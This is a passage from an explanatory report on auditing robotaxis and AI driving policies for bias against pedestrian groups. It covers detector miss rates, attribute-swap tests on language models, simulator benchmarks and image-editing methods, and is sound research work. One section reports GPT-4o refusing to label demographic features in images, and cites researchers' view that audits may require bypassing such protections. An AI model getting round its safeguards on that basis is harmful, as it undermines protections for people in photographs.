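A brief search found no staged-crossing test that compares how robotaxis treat different groups. The closest evidence comes from one journalist. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that did not stop when he tried to cross his street in San Francisco. One person's crossings cannot show a difference between groups, but they show that an outsider can record such encounters without the company's help.

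According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion. Fowler took one step off the kerb and then stopped, which the software may have treated as hesitation, so actors in a comparison would have to step off in the same way each time. Wheelchair users cannot show intent with a step, so the auditor would also need to find out which of their movements the car responds to.

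Waymo also said that its car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. A car with this rule could reproduce human bias without detecting anyone's skin tone. If human drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, the robotaxi beside them will too, which makes the other cars' behaviour a proxy for race. The auditor can check for this by comparing crossings where the robotaxi arrives alone with those where it arrives beside other cars.

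Robotaxis are easier to test than human drivers in one respect. In Portland each crossing involved different drivers, so the results describe an average over many people. If a company's robotaxis share the same software, every encounter tests the same policy until the next update. If the auditor switches between the groups at random within each day, an update will affect both about equally.

### What pedestrian detectors miss

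Researchers can also measure outcome gaps in one component of the car, such as the pedestrian detector, a network that draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight publicly available detectors on 8,311 street images, with 16,070 labels for sex, 20,115 for age and 3,513 for skin tone. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. They counted a person as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the correct one by more than half.

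The first version of the paper, which had a different title, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 7.52 percentage points. In the final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the skin-tone gap is 0.44 points in the other direction. Its main finding is that detectors miss children more often than adults, by 20.14 points. The table gives the final miss rates in per cent, averaged over the eight detectors.

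| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Light-skinned | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark-skinned | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The reversal on skin tone most likely comes from a change in how the team ran or scored the detectors. New images cannot explain it, because both versions give the same numbers of detectors, images and labels. An auditor's result can depend just as heavily on such choices, which is a good reason for auditors to publish their code and raw detections along with their conclusions.

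Skin tone may still affect detection even though the average gap is small. All four general-purpose object detectors missed light-skinned people more often, while three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, so the differences partly cancel in the average. The published percentages also imply that only 119 of the labelled dark-skinned pedestrians appeared at night, when skin tone might matter most. For a detector that misses almost half of all pedestrians, a sample that small gives the miss rate a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

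The evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults is much stronger. The difference appears in all eight detectors and is statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. It also held when Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults to make the group sizes less unequal. The average understates the problem for the better detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, about five times the rate, while PRNet, a much weaker detector on these images, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children.

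### Size, posture and hidden legs

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to size, because detectors struggle with small objects and children take up fewer pixels. A child 1.2 m tall appears as large at 20 m as a 1.8 m adult does at 30 m. To separate size from age, an auditor would compare children with adults far enough away to have the same height in pixels. If the gap disappeared, the detector would be responding to size rather than another sign of childhood. It would still detect children later than adults, which is a serious fault in a car that should take extra care around children.

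Posture and hidden body parts could also explain gaps between groups. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using the recorded positions of their joints. The detectors more often missed people with their legs together, with straight elbows, or in side view, the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car. Hiding the hips, knees and ankles reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. If people in one group more often stand still or walk behind parked cars, detectors could miss them more often without responding to their sex, age or skin tone.

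The dataset has no labels for those three features, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not test this. By the confounding formula, a posture that raises the miss rate by 10 points and is 12 points more common among women would produce a gap of 1.2 points, about the size of the overall sex gap in Li's results. Posture is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between children and adults, because even a posture that raised the miss rate by 30 points would have to be 67 points more common among children to produce that gap.

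### From a missed image to late braking

A gap in detection rates doesn't by itself show a hidden criterion, because the car doesn't rely on a single image to decide when to brake. Suppose its camera takes ten images a second, and each gives the detector an independent chance to find a pedestrian. At the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, the detector finds an adult in 76% of images and a child in 56%. If the car brakes at the first detection, it needs an average of 1.3 images for the adult and 1.8 for the child. It therefore brakes about 0.05 s later for the child, and at 8 m/s it travels about 0.4 m in that time.

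If the car waits for three detections in a row, so that it doesn't brake for shadows, it needs 5.3 images on average for the adult and 10.6 for the child. It brakes about half a second later for the child and travels another 4.3 m in that time, roughly the distance it needs to brake to a halt on a dry road. With the same detector, a 20-point gap can therefore hardly matter or cause a crash, depending on the braking rule. Real misses tend to come in runs, because a child behind a parked car stays hidden from one image to the next, so actual delays could differ a good deal from these figures.

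The share of pedestrians a detector misses also depends on the confidence threshold. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. For Cascade R-CNN, the figures were 1% and 11%. A manufacturer chooses this threshold and may combine the camera with radar or laser sensors, which measure distance instead of colour. A gap between groups in a research detector's results is therefore a reason to test a particular car, but it does not establish the size or even the direction of the gap in that car.

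## What happens when only the person's description changes?

An attribute-swap test changes one personal feature, holds everything else fixed and compares the actions. The Portland researchers could only approximate this by using similar men in identical shirts. The test is easier with a trained model, because an auditor can run the model twice on inputs that differ by a single phrase.

### Same scene, different person

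Let π(x, f) be 1 if the policy stops in scene x for a person with feature f, and 0 if it does not. In this notation, an outcome gap is a difference between two averages:

(average of π over the scenes where one group crossed) − (average of π over the scenes where the other group crossed).

The two sets of scenes differ, which lets in confounding. An attribute-swap test uses a single set of scenes:

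average of [π(x, f) − π(x, f′)] over all the scenes.

Each scene appears once with each value of the feature, so x cannot differ between the two halves. Any remaining difference comes from the feature. In the earlier example of quiet streets and fast roads, a swap test would show no difference between the groups.

Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits men and women at equal rates but takes only the women who faced fewer barriers. Similarly, a delay in some scenes can cancel out an advantage in others. A swap test reveals both if the auditor looks at individual scenes, but averaging the results can hide them.

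The test measures only the direct effect of the feature and leaves out whatever usually comes with it, such as the way a wheelchair user moves.

### 3,157 crossings in words

Yoldas and colleagues ran this test on language models, which some researchers want to use to make a car's decisions. They started with 23,812 images, each with one labelled pedestrian, from three public driving datasets, and picked the 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. Qwen-3-VL described each scene in at most five sentences. The team deleted mentions of gender and discarded any description that already implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios.

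Each scenario has an original version with no personal information, and further versions that state the person's sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or level of wealth. Disability has 13 labels, including "wheelchair user", "autistic" and "nondisabled". With the original, that makes 14 versions of each of the 3,157 scenarios, or 44,198 texts. Other versions combine sex with a second feature.

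Four language models had to decide whether the car should stop. The team counted the answer to which each model gave the highest probability as its decision. This removes random variation between runs, so if a model answers two versions of a scenario differently, the added words are the reason.

| Model | Description of the pedestrian | Stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Sex not stated | 92% |
| Qwen-3 | Female | 61% |
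| Qwen-3 | Paralysed | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 | Paralysed | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 | Any other disability label | 99.6–100% |
| Mistral | Female | 98% |
| Mistral | Male | 97% |

GPT-4o also stopped almost every time, and most of its differences between groups were not statistically significant. Qwen-3 varied most, with a median stop rate of about 70% across all descriptions. Its stop rate fell from 92% to 61% when the text called the pedestrian female. Every version uses the same scenes, so at least 980 of them changed from "stop" to "don't stop". In the original recordings, all those pedestrians went on to cross.

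The 10% rate for "paralysed" is harder to interpret because the text seems to contradict itself by describing a pedestrian as both paralysed and trying to cross. Qwen-3 may have treated the person as unable to enter the road. That would still be a dangerous error, since a paralysed person can cross in a powered wheelchair. The apparent contradiction also cannot explain the low rates for "nonspeaking" and "ADHD", which were among Qwen-3's lowest for disability, because neither is a reason to expect someone to stay on the kerb.

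### The effect of mentioning anything at all

The 31-point fall for women is not a measure of bias against women, because two things changed at once. The text mentioned the pedestrian's sex, and the sex it mentioned was female. The fall is the sum of two parts,

(not stated − male) + (male − female),

and only the second part compares women with men. Qwen-3 did stop significantly less often for women than for men, so sex accounts for some of the fall, but the mere mention of it may account for the rest. With Mistral, mentioning sex had the opposite effect, and the stop rate was lowest when the text left it out.

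An auditor can measure the effect of merely mentioning a detail with a placebo edit, one that should not change the correct action, such as adding "the pedestrian has a library card." *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter for policies that plan from camera images. Removing a nearby pedestrian moved the planned path more than an irrelevant night-style edit did in only 4–23% of scenes.

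The disability labels in the benchmark by Yoldas and colleagues already include something close to a placebo. Qwen-3 stopped most often when the text gave the person's disability status as "unclear", "able-bodied", "normal" or "nondisabled". Those versions and the "nonspeaking" version all mention disability status, so the mention alone cannot explain why Qwen-3 stopped less often for "nonspeaking". The disability result is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison of 61% with 92%.

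Even a well-controlled swap doesn't show why the answer changed. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which swaps demographic descriptions in a study of misinformation, cautions that changed answers do not always mean stereotyping, and that a low rate of change does not guarantee fairness because a model may still respond to correlated features.

In driving, the difference may also be deliberate. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a system that uses separate braking distances for children, adults and seniors. A swap test would flag these differences, but the developers have declared the rule, so it is not a hidden criterion. The auditor would then check whether the differences in risk justify the differences in distance.

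### Hundreds of comparisons

Yoldas and colleagues compared the labels in pairs and called a difference significant if p, the probability of a difference at least that large when none exists, was below 5%. The 14 disability labels alone give 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, and the seven single features together give 214. We would therefore expect an unbiased model to produce about 214 × 0.05 ≈ 11 false alarms. The team describes no correction for the number of comparisons.

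The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 214 pairs would need p below 0.00023. Qwen-3's 31-point fall easily meets that threshold, because the standard error of the difference is only about one point. Mistral's one-point difference between women and men does not meet it, since the rounded rates give p ≈ 0.01. That would be too high even if we corrected for only the six comparisons within sex (0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008).

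That calculation may be too strict, however. The chi-square test that the team used treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different scenes, which ignores the main strength of the design. McNemar's test uses the pairing:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

where b is the number of scenes in which Mistral stopped for the woman but not for the man, and c is the number in which it did the reverse. The published rates imply that b − c is about 32 and that b + c lies somewhere between 32 and 158. So z could be anywhere from 2.5, which is modest evidence, to 5.7, which is overwhelming. An auditor should therefore publish how many scenes changed in each direction as well as the rates.

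Agreement between models also helps to separate real effects from false alarms. All four models stopped less often when the person was described as "paralysed", which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the sexes went in opposite directions in Qwen-3 and Mistral.

A statistically significant difference can be tiny. GPT-4o stopped less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, and the team gives half a percentage point as an example of how small its significant differences were. That is about 16 of 3,157 scenes. With enough scenes, almost any difference becomes significant, so the auditor also has to ask how often it would matter. In the invented fleet described earlier, the affected group has 12,000 encounters a day, so half a point would mean 60 more failures to stop every day if the cars followed such answers.

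Testing one feature at a time can miss combined effects. For example, Qwen-3's stop rates were especially low for some combinations of sex with disability, ethnicity or age. But testing combinations requires many more comparisons, since the 56 versions that combine sex and disability give 1,540 pairs.

Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, avoided pairwise testing by fitting one statistical model to all the answers. They gave several language models 13,122 crash dilemmas, each a choice between saving passengers and saving pedestrians. The dilemmas covered every combination (3⁸ × 2) of nine factors. The size, age mix, sex mix and risk of death of each group had three values each, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally had two. The expected number of deaths, age and gender all significantly affected GPT-4's choices. In an approved car, weighting by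 age or gender would be the kind that German and EU law forbids in unavoidable crashes.

### A weaker test for images

Changing only the person is harder in a photograph than in a written description, because no dataset shows the same street at the same moment with a different person in it. Yoldas and colleagues therefore devised a "self-consistency" test for models that read images and ran it on all 23,812 images. The test keeps only scenes in which the model has answered that the pedestrian means to cross and that the car must stop. In separate prompts, the team then asked whether the car should stop and what the person's sex, skin tone, religion and other features were. They grouped people by the model's answers about these features and compared stop rates between the groups.

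Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop for 7% of the people it classified as "fair white" and 0% of those it classified as dark-skinned. This matches the direction of the human bias in Portland, but the rate did not fall steadily as skin got darker, since it was higher for "brown" (6%) than for "medium". Another model, SPHINX, showed the reverse pattern, with stop rates of 20% for people it classified as Black and 10% for those it classified as White. LLaVA-NeXT's stop rate was 50% for people it classified as Indian and under 4% for most other groups.

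These results show only an association, because the groups appear in different pictures. A dim street could make Qwen-2.5-VL more likely to guess dark skin and, independently, less likely to answer "stop". The guesses may also be wrong, so, as the team points out, a gap means that the model yields more often when it predicts that someone belongs to a group, not necessarily that it yields more often to actual members of that group.

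Selecting scenes by the model's own answers can also hide bias. For example, a model might recognise the need to stop in 90 of 100 scenes with light-skinned pedestrians but only 60 of 100 with dark-skinned ones. If the test keeps only those scenes and the model answers "stop" in a third of them, the measured rate is 33% for both groups, although the model would have stopped for 30 light-skinned people and only 20 dark-skinned ones.

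The low median stop rates, which ranged from 1% to 30%, are a problem in themselves because the test counts only images for which the model has already said that the car must stop. Answers that contradict each other this often are a poor measure of what the model would do if it controlled a car.

### When the model refuses the question

The image test has no result for GPT-4o because the model refused to answer questions about the gender, ethnicity or other demographic features of the people in the images. The text test avoided this problem by stating the features in the prompt.

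Such refusals can protect people in photographs, but they only prevent the model from naming a feature. The feature may still affect its other answers, including whether the car should stop. Yoldas and colleagues conclude that bias audits may require bypassing these protections.

In this test, an auditor could avoid triggering the refusal by having human annotators label the people in the images and asking the model only about crossing and stopping. This would also remove errors caused by the model's guesses, though the groups of images would still differ in other ways. If an audit needs the model's own guesses, the developer could give the auditor access to a version that doesn't refuse.

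### An answer is not a brake command

So far, swap tests have produced only short answers to questions about a static scene. Apart from GPT-4o, the models that Yoldas and colleagues tested had only about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none was a finished driving policy.

Such answers also depend on the language of the prompt. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, had three language models choose between aggressive, neutral and conservative actions in everyday traffic. The models chose more assertive actions when prompted in Chinese or French than in English. The pedestrians included children, students, elderly people, police officers and pregnant people. All three models became more protective when vulnerable road users appeared, but Bao, Zhao and Li stress that the models only chose actions and did not carry them out.

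Written reasoning and planned movement can diverge even within one driving policy. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested the reasoning model Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes with a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead. When they turned that vehicle from lane-aligned to broadside, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the model's planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 m. They treat this only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle also changed the camera image.

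For a bias audit, this means a policy might drive the same way for everyone even if its answers vary with a pedestrian's sex, or drive differently depending on sex even if its answers are identical.

### Swapping the pedestrian in a simulator

A closed-loop test measures the driving itself, because the policy's actions change what happens next. In a simulator, an auditor can repeat the same street and traffic with a different person at the kerb. About a dozen searches found no closed-loop study that varies a pedestrian's skin tone, sex or disability.

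The closest match is *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the same location and traffic but changes one thing, such as the type of obstacle. The researchers ran seven trained policies with three random seeds each. To check that the changed routes were still drivable, they also ran a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data. The table gives success rates for the four strongest trained policies and the rule-based driver.

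| Policy | Standard routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

These averages cover 17 kinds of change, some of them drastic, such as a wall across the road. The changes most like swapping one person for another altered the appearance of something the car had to brake for. These had a milder effect, lowering a combined score of driving quality and success by an average of 7.2% across the four strongest policies. When animals replaced crossing pedestrians, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to animals with a humanlike structure, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles.

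In another swap, an ordinary car replaced an emergency vehicle that crossed a junction without the right of way. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo then collided more often. PlanT 2.0 gets the true positions of objects from the simulator, so missed detections cannot explain its collisions. Its planner must have responded differently to the two vehicles.

The benchmark also includes placebo edits, such as adding a crowd standing safely on the pavement. Most policies handled these edits well, but PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average. An auditor who swapped one pedestrian for another would need to know about such reactions before attributing a change in speed to the pedestrian's personal features.

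Much of what a demographic version would need already exists. *RESFL* (2025) labels CARLA's pedestrian models on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale but uses them only to test detection. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also tests only a detector in CARLA. It found little effect of sex or skin tone, but the detector performed poorly on child-sized pedestrians unless they were close to the car. A null result for skin tone is hard to interpret if clothes cover most of a simulated body, because the swap then changes very few pixels.

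*HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) adds 4,730 recorded human movements to the CARLA driving simulator. Driving policies that rarely or never collided on CARLA's standard benchmark had up to 7.43 collisions per kilometre with these more realistic pedestrians. HABIT varies how people move, not who they are, but an auditor could use it to test whether a policy responds to who the pedestrian is by giving two different bodies exactly the same stride.

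Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary car in the path of Alpamayo 1.5 in 24 reconstructed street scenes, and the rate of frontal collisions rose by 54 percentage points. To check for variation between repeated runs, they also ran the unedited scenes a second time and found no comparable shift.

With paired runs, the number of pairs an auditor needs is roughly

n = 7.84 × (s / d)²,

where d is the delay to detect and s is the standard deviation of the difference in braking time within pairs. If s is 0.3 s, about 18 pairs are enough to detect a delay of 0.2 s, compared with about 100 encounters per group in the roadside example.

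## What does editing the camera image reveal?

A counterfactual edit changes one thing in a real camera frame, for example by erasing a pedestrian. The auditor runs the policy on both versions and compares the paths it plans. The edit starts from a real frame because a policy trained on real camera images may respond differently to the computer-generated people in a driving simulator than to real people.

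### How to erase a pedestrian

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, by Ruolin Yang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the Check-Up, a full procedure for testing driving policies. The team starts from public recordings that come with a 3D box around each pedestrian. Software projects the box into the camera image to locate the person, and a second program marks the person's exact pixels. The team widens this mask by nine pixels and uses an inpainting model, which fills holes in pictures, to repaint the masked area as empty street. For the one tested policy that also uses laser data, they delete the laser points inside the box too.

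When auditors erase an object from a camera image, the repainted area has to look real. Panda and colleagues, who erased objects to test Alpamayo 1, decided against blacking out or blurring them because a policy might react to the strange patch rather than to the missing object.

An independent detector then checks whether the pedestrian is gone. In the Check-Up, it found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones, so a few removals left something visible. This check cannot show whether the rest of the street stayed the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds a test for that, which accepts an edit only if colour and structure change enough inside the mask and very little outside it.

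To compare two planned paths X and Y, Yang and colleagues take the car's planned position every 0.1 s for 2.5 s and average the distance between the two:

D(X, Y) = average over t of ‖X(t) − Y(t)‖.

At the crossing, a car that brakes at once from 8 m/s stops 1.6 m before one that brakes 0.2 s later, and D is 1.2 m. If both cars start braking 2 s later, the same 0.2 s delay gives a D of only 0.06 m, because the plan ends before the paths have separated. An auditor should therefore choose frames close to the point where the car has to brake.

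The Check-Up uses D twice:

F = D(original, pedestrian removed)

I = D(original, night-style version)

The night-style edit darkens and desaturates the image and adds a blue tint and some noise, but leaves every object in place. If a policy's output depends on the pedestrian and not on the lighting, F should be much larger than I.

### Earlier edits

Two methods from 2022 prepared the way for editing camera images. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) edited recorded tracks, the lists of positions and speeds that motion-forecasting models take as input instead of images. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user who might influence the driver, on average 13% of those present. The team then deleted everyone else, which should not have changed the forecast. The forecast error still changed by 25–38% of its original size, depending on the model. The team averaged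 the size of the changes and ignored their direction, because increases and decreases would otherwise have partly cancelled out. For one model, the error fell in 43% of scenes.

They also deleted the relevant road users to check that the models used them. This changed the error by an average of 0.145 m, compared with 0.051 m when they deleted an equal number of irrelevant road users. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) later objected to deleting all the irrelevant road users at once. If two pedestrians block the same lane, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the car go. Editing tracks also can't show whether a model uses skin tone, because tracks don't record it.

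Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, worked on street photographs and in the opposite direction. Their program starts from the decision it wants and searches for a small change to the image that produces it. They applied it to a network that classifies a scene as "move forward" or "stop". A generator rebuilds the photograph from its layout and a code z for the look of each kind of object, and the search minimises

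(penalty for missing the opposite decision) + λ × (squared distance of z from the original code).

The search often changed traffic lights or brake lights, which should affect driving decisions. It also flipped the decision by adding green or red gleams to the fronts of buildings, and it found this dependence without anyone having to suspect it in advance. An auditor could limit such a search to the pixels that show people and see whether it alters their skin or their clothes. A flip would show that an image with those changes can alter the decision, but not how often such images occur in the policy's input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a successor called OCTET, which can also move objects.

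Other researchers edit images to test a model's written reasoning, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), or to examine features inside a network, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026).

### How six policies reacted to a pedestrian

Yang and colleagues tested six released driving policies, three of them vision-language-action models. In all six, erasing the pedestrian from the camera image moved the planned path less than making the image look like night did, on average only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far.

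Part of this may be legitimate, since a careful driver slows down in the dark. But three of the policies planned to drive faster, DiffusionDrive by 37%, and passed 0.24–0.47 m closer to the pedestrian. The edit also hid some pedestrians, because the detector found only 89.9% of pedestrians in the darkened images. When the team counted only edits that the detector confirmed, the ratios rose to 0.30–0.64, still well below one.

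Because a path can move without avoiding anyone, the team counted a response as avoidance only if the path moved by at least 0.5 m and gained at least 0.5 m of average clearance from the pedestrian. Where they had a night-style plan for comparison, F also had to exceed I. In 246 scenes from Singapore, 35 of the 1,476 combinations of scene and policy met these criteria.

That count is a poor test of the policies, because most of the recorded cars were standing still and did not need to change their plans. The team also ran each scene with the car's reported speed set to 4 and 8 m/s, and kept the cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian actually went. Of these 787 cases, 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance.

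The false speeds are a weakness, because the policy's training data probably never paired pictures from a parked car with a speed of 8 m/s. But at the recorded speeds alone, one case in 53 (also 1.9%) qualified.

Collisions depended mainly on how far a policy planned to drive. DiffusionDrive planned about half the human driver's distance and seldom reached the pedestrian. SimLingo planned more than twice the human driver's distance. At 8 m/s, its path hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and in 36.6% when the pedestrian had been erased from the image.

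Before looking at any results from Singapore, the team wrote down seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. They then tested the predictions on 148 Singapore frames, using only five of the six policies because a newer version had replaced the sixth.

| Prediction from Boston | Held in Singapore? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting moves every policy more than the pedestrian | Yes | Highest upper limit for the ratio: 0.70 |
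| Policies keep their order in distance planned | Yes | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Policies keep their order in steadiness when no reaction is needed | Yes | Rank correlation 0.60 |
| SimLingo collides most, whether or not the pedestrian is visible | Yes | Rates 2.7 points apart |
| Safety gained by seeing the pedestrian stays below 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 | No | Upper limits for two policies exceeded 0.15 |
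| More than 70% of measured values stay within their Boston ranges | No | 60% did |
| Policies whose paths shift in less similar directions under the two edits change less between cities | No | The reverse (−0.90) |

The steadiness result is weak because it only just reached the threshold the team had set, and five policies in random order would reach a correlation of 0.60 about one time in six. The lighting result is much better supported, and the team estimates that 14 frames are enough to establish it for any of the policies. An auditor who measures a bias in one city can therefore hope that its direction holds in another, but should measure its size again there.

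### When no difference means nothing

These weak reactions affect how an auditor should read a clean result. Take one frame in three versions: a pedestrian with feature f, the same pedestrian with f′, and an empty road. Because D is an average of distances, it obeys the triangle inequality:

D(f, f′) ≤ D(f, empty) + D(f′, empty).

If erasing either version of the person moves the path by only 0.05 m, swapping one version for the other cannot move it by more than 0.10 m. Such a policy would pass a test for bias by skin tone, sex or disability because it barely responds to anyone. Passing would not show how it treats people in scenes where it does react, or after its developer has trained it to brake.

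Several driving models react only weakly to what the camera shows. Cercola and colleagues examined 273 recorded moments with a stationary object near the car's path. The length of Alpamayo 1.5's planned path had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the car's own speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Senna, another driving model, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was ahead, although it often mentioned the vehicle in its text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced the camera images with a contradictory scene, and the model's planning scores hardly changed.

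Other policies do use their visual input. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a simulated scene in which a VLA slowed for a stationary car but drove on without reacting when the researchers removed its visual input.

A test can find no effect even with a good policy, depending on which frames the auditor chooses. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. In most other frames, the right response to a pedestrian is to carry on. An auditor who reports no difference between people should therefore also report how far the path moved when the person was removed from the image. The Check-Up estimates that establishing whether seeing a pedestrian made a policy's path any safer would take between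 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy.

### Swapping the person

The Check-Up erases people from the image but does not alter them. For models that take images as input, Yoldas and colleagues leave swaps within the same scene to future work. The method is easy to adapt, as an invented example shows.

An auditor collects 200 frames in which the car must soon brake for a pedestrian. Half show light-skinned people and half dark-skinned. For each frame, an image editor repaints the person's skin twice in a light tone and twice in a dark one, and also produces a version with an empty road. Two repaints in the same tone form a placebo edit, because they differ only in incidental details of the editing. The table gives the mean displacement D for three imaginary policies.

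| Comparison | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tone, painted twice (placebo) | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Light tone and dark tone (swap) | 0.28 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Person and empty road (removal) | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 0.12 m |

For policy A, the swap moves the path an average of 0.18 m more than the placebo does. If this difference varies between frames with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√200 ≈ 0.035 m, and the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.25 m. The interval excludes zero, so policy A depends on the repainted skin tone. The average could come from a slight shift in every frame or from a 0.2 s delay that moves the path 1.2 m in 15% of frames, so the auditor has to look at individual frames.

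D has no direction, so the auditor also needs to know which version of the person gets the longer path. If the dark-skinned version gets it in half the frames and the light-skinned version gets it in the other half, the policy is erratic but does not consistently favour either group.

Policies B and C have the same swap result, but it supports different conclusions about each. B clearly responds to people, so the auditor can conclude that skin tone adds less than about 0.07 m on average. That limit is still consistent with a 0.2 s delay in up to 6% of frames. C barely responds to whether a person is present, so the auditor can't learn anything about skin tone from its result.

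The auditor needed the placebo to judge policy A. Yang and colleagues pasted repainted patches onto empty road as a placebo and found that the patches alone had 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. Policy A's extra 0.18 m is 12% of its removal effect, so repainting alone could have produced a shift of that size. The night-style edit would be a poor substitute because it changes the whole picture and moves paths so far that almost any swap would look harmless by comparison.

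Auditors could also use two similar controls from research on models that answer questions about pictures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instructed an image editor to leave 500 pictures unchanged, and the model's answers shifted much less than when the same editor removed an object. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated its object removals with a second inpainting model and found the same overall pattern in the 1,306 new scenes.

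### Editors that change more than the auditor asked

A placebo works only if the editor leaves the feature unchanged, and current editors often fail to do so. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour. The editors produced 5,040 images, and 62–71% of each editor's images had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. AI models scored the images. Human raters saw less lightening but confirmed that it differed by race.

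An auditor who adds a wheelchair this way may therefore also lighten the person's skin, and a placebo repaint of a dark-skinned pedestrian may become a small skin-colour swap. Auditors can measure skin colour before and after each edit and discard edits that change it unintentionally. More precise prompts also help. When Seo and colleagues described the person's appearance in the prompt, unwanted changes of race fell sharply for Black and Indian portraits with the one editor they analysed.

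Adding an object to an image is harder than removing one. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the best editor succeeded in 90% of attempts to remove a vehicle from a roadside image and 77% of attempts to insert one. An inserted vehicle must have the right size, direction, lighting and contact with the ground, and so must an inserted wheelchair.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the apparent race and sex of people in 48 workplace photographs, producing 480 versions. They confined the edits mostly to the face, which by their measure changed about six times as much as the rest of the picture. Even so, 12.1% of the versions had a different facial expression from most other versions of the same photograph. A smile hardly matters to a braking decision, but an unintended turn of the head might, because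 it suggests that the person has seen the car.

Some features are hard to edit in isolation. Chen and colleagues edited the face but left the body unchanged, so some of their pictures combine a woman's face with a man's build and clothes. Models guessed different salaries for men and women, and the gap was larger in these mismatched pictures (0.148 on the team's scale) than in matched ones (0.112). *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives an example of an age edit in which the instruction "old" added glasses under one wording of the prompt but not under another. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) argues that an editor needs an explicit causal model of which features should change along with the edited one. An auditor would therefore need to publish a list of what the edit was allowed to alter.

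Distance limits what a swap can test. A face takes up about an eighth of an adult's height, so the face of a pedestrian 50 pixels tall is about six pixels high. *InsightBoard* (2026) describes a pilot dataset in which 6,614 of 10,344 pedestrians have their skin tone marked as unknown. If people cannot make out a feature in an image, a policy may not be able to either, and swapping that feature will probably show no effect.

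### Darkness, other cameras and moving cars

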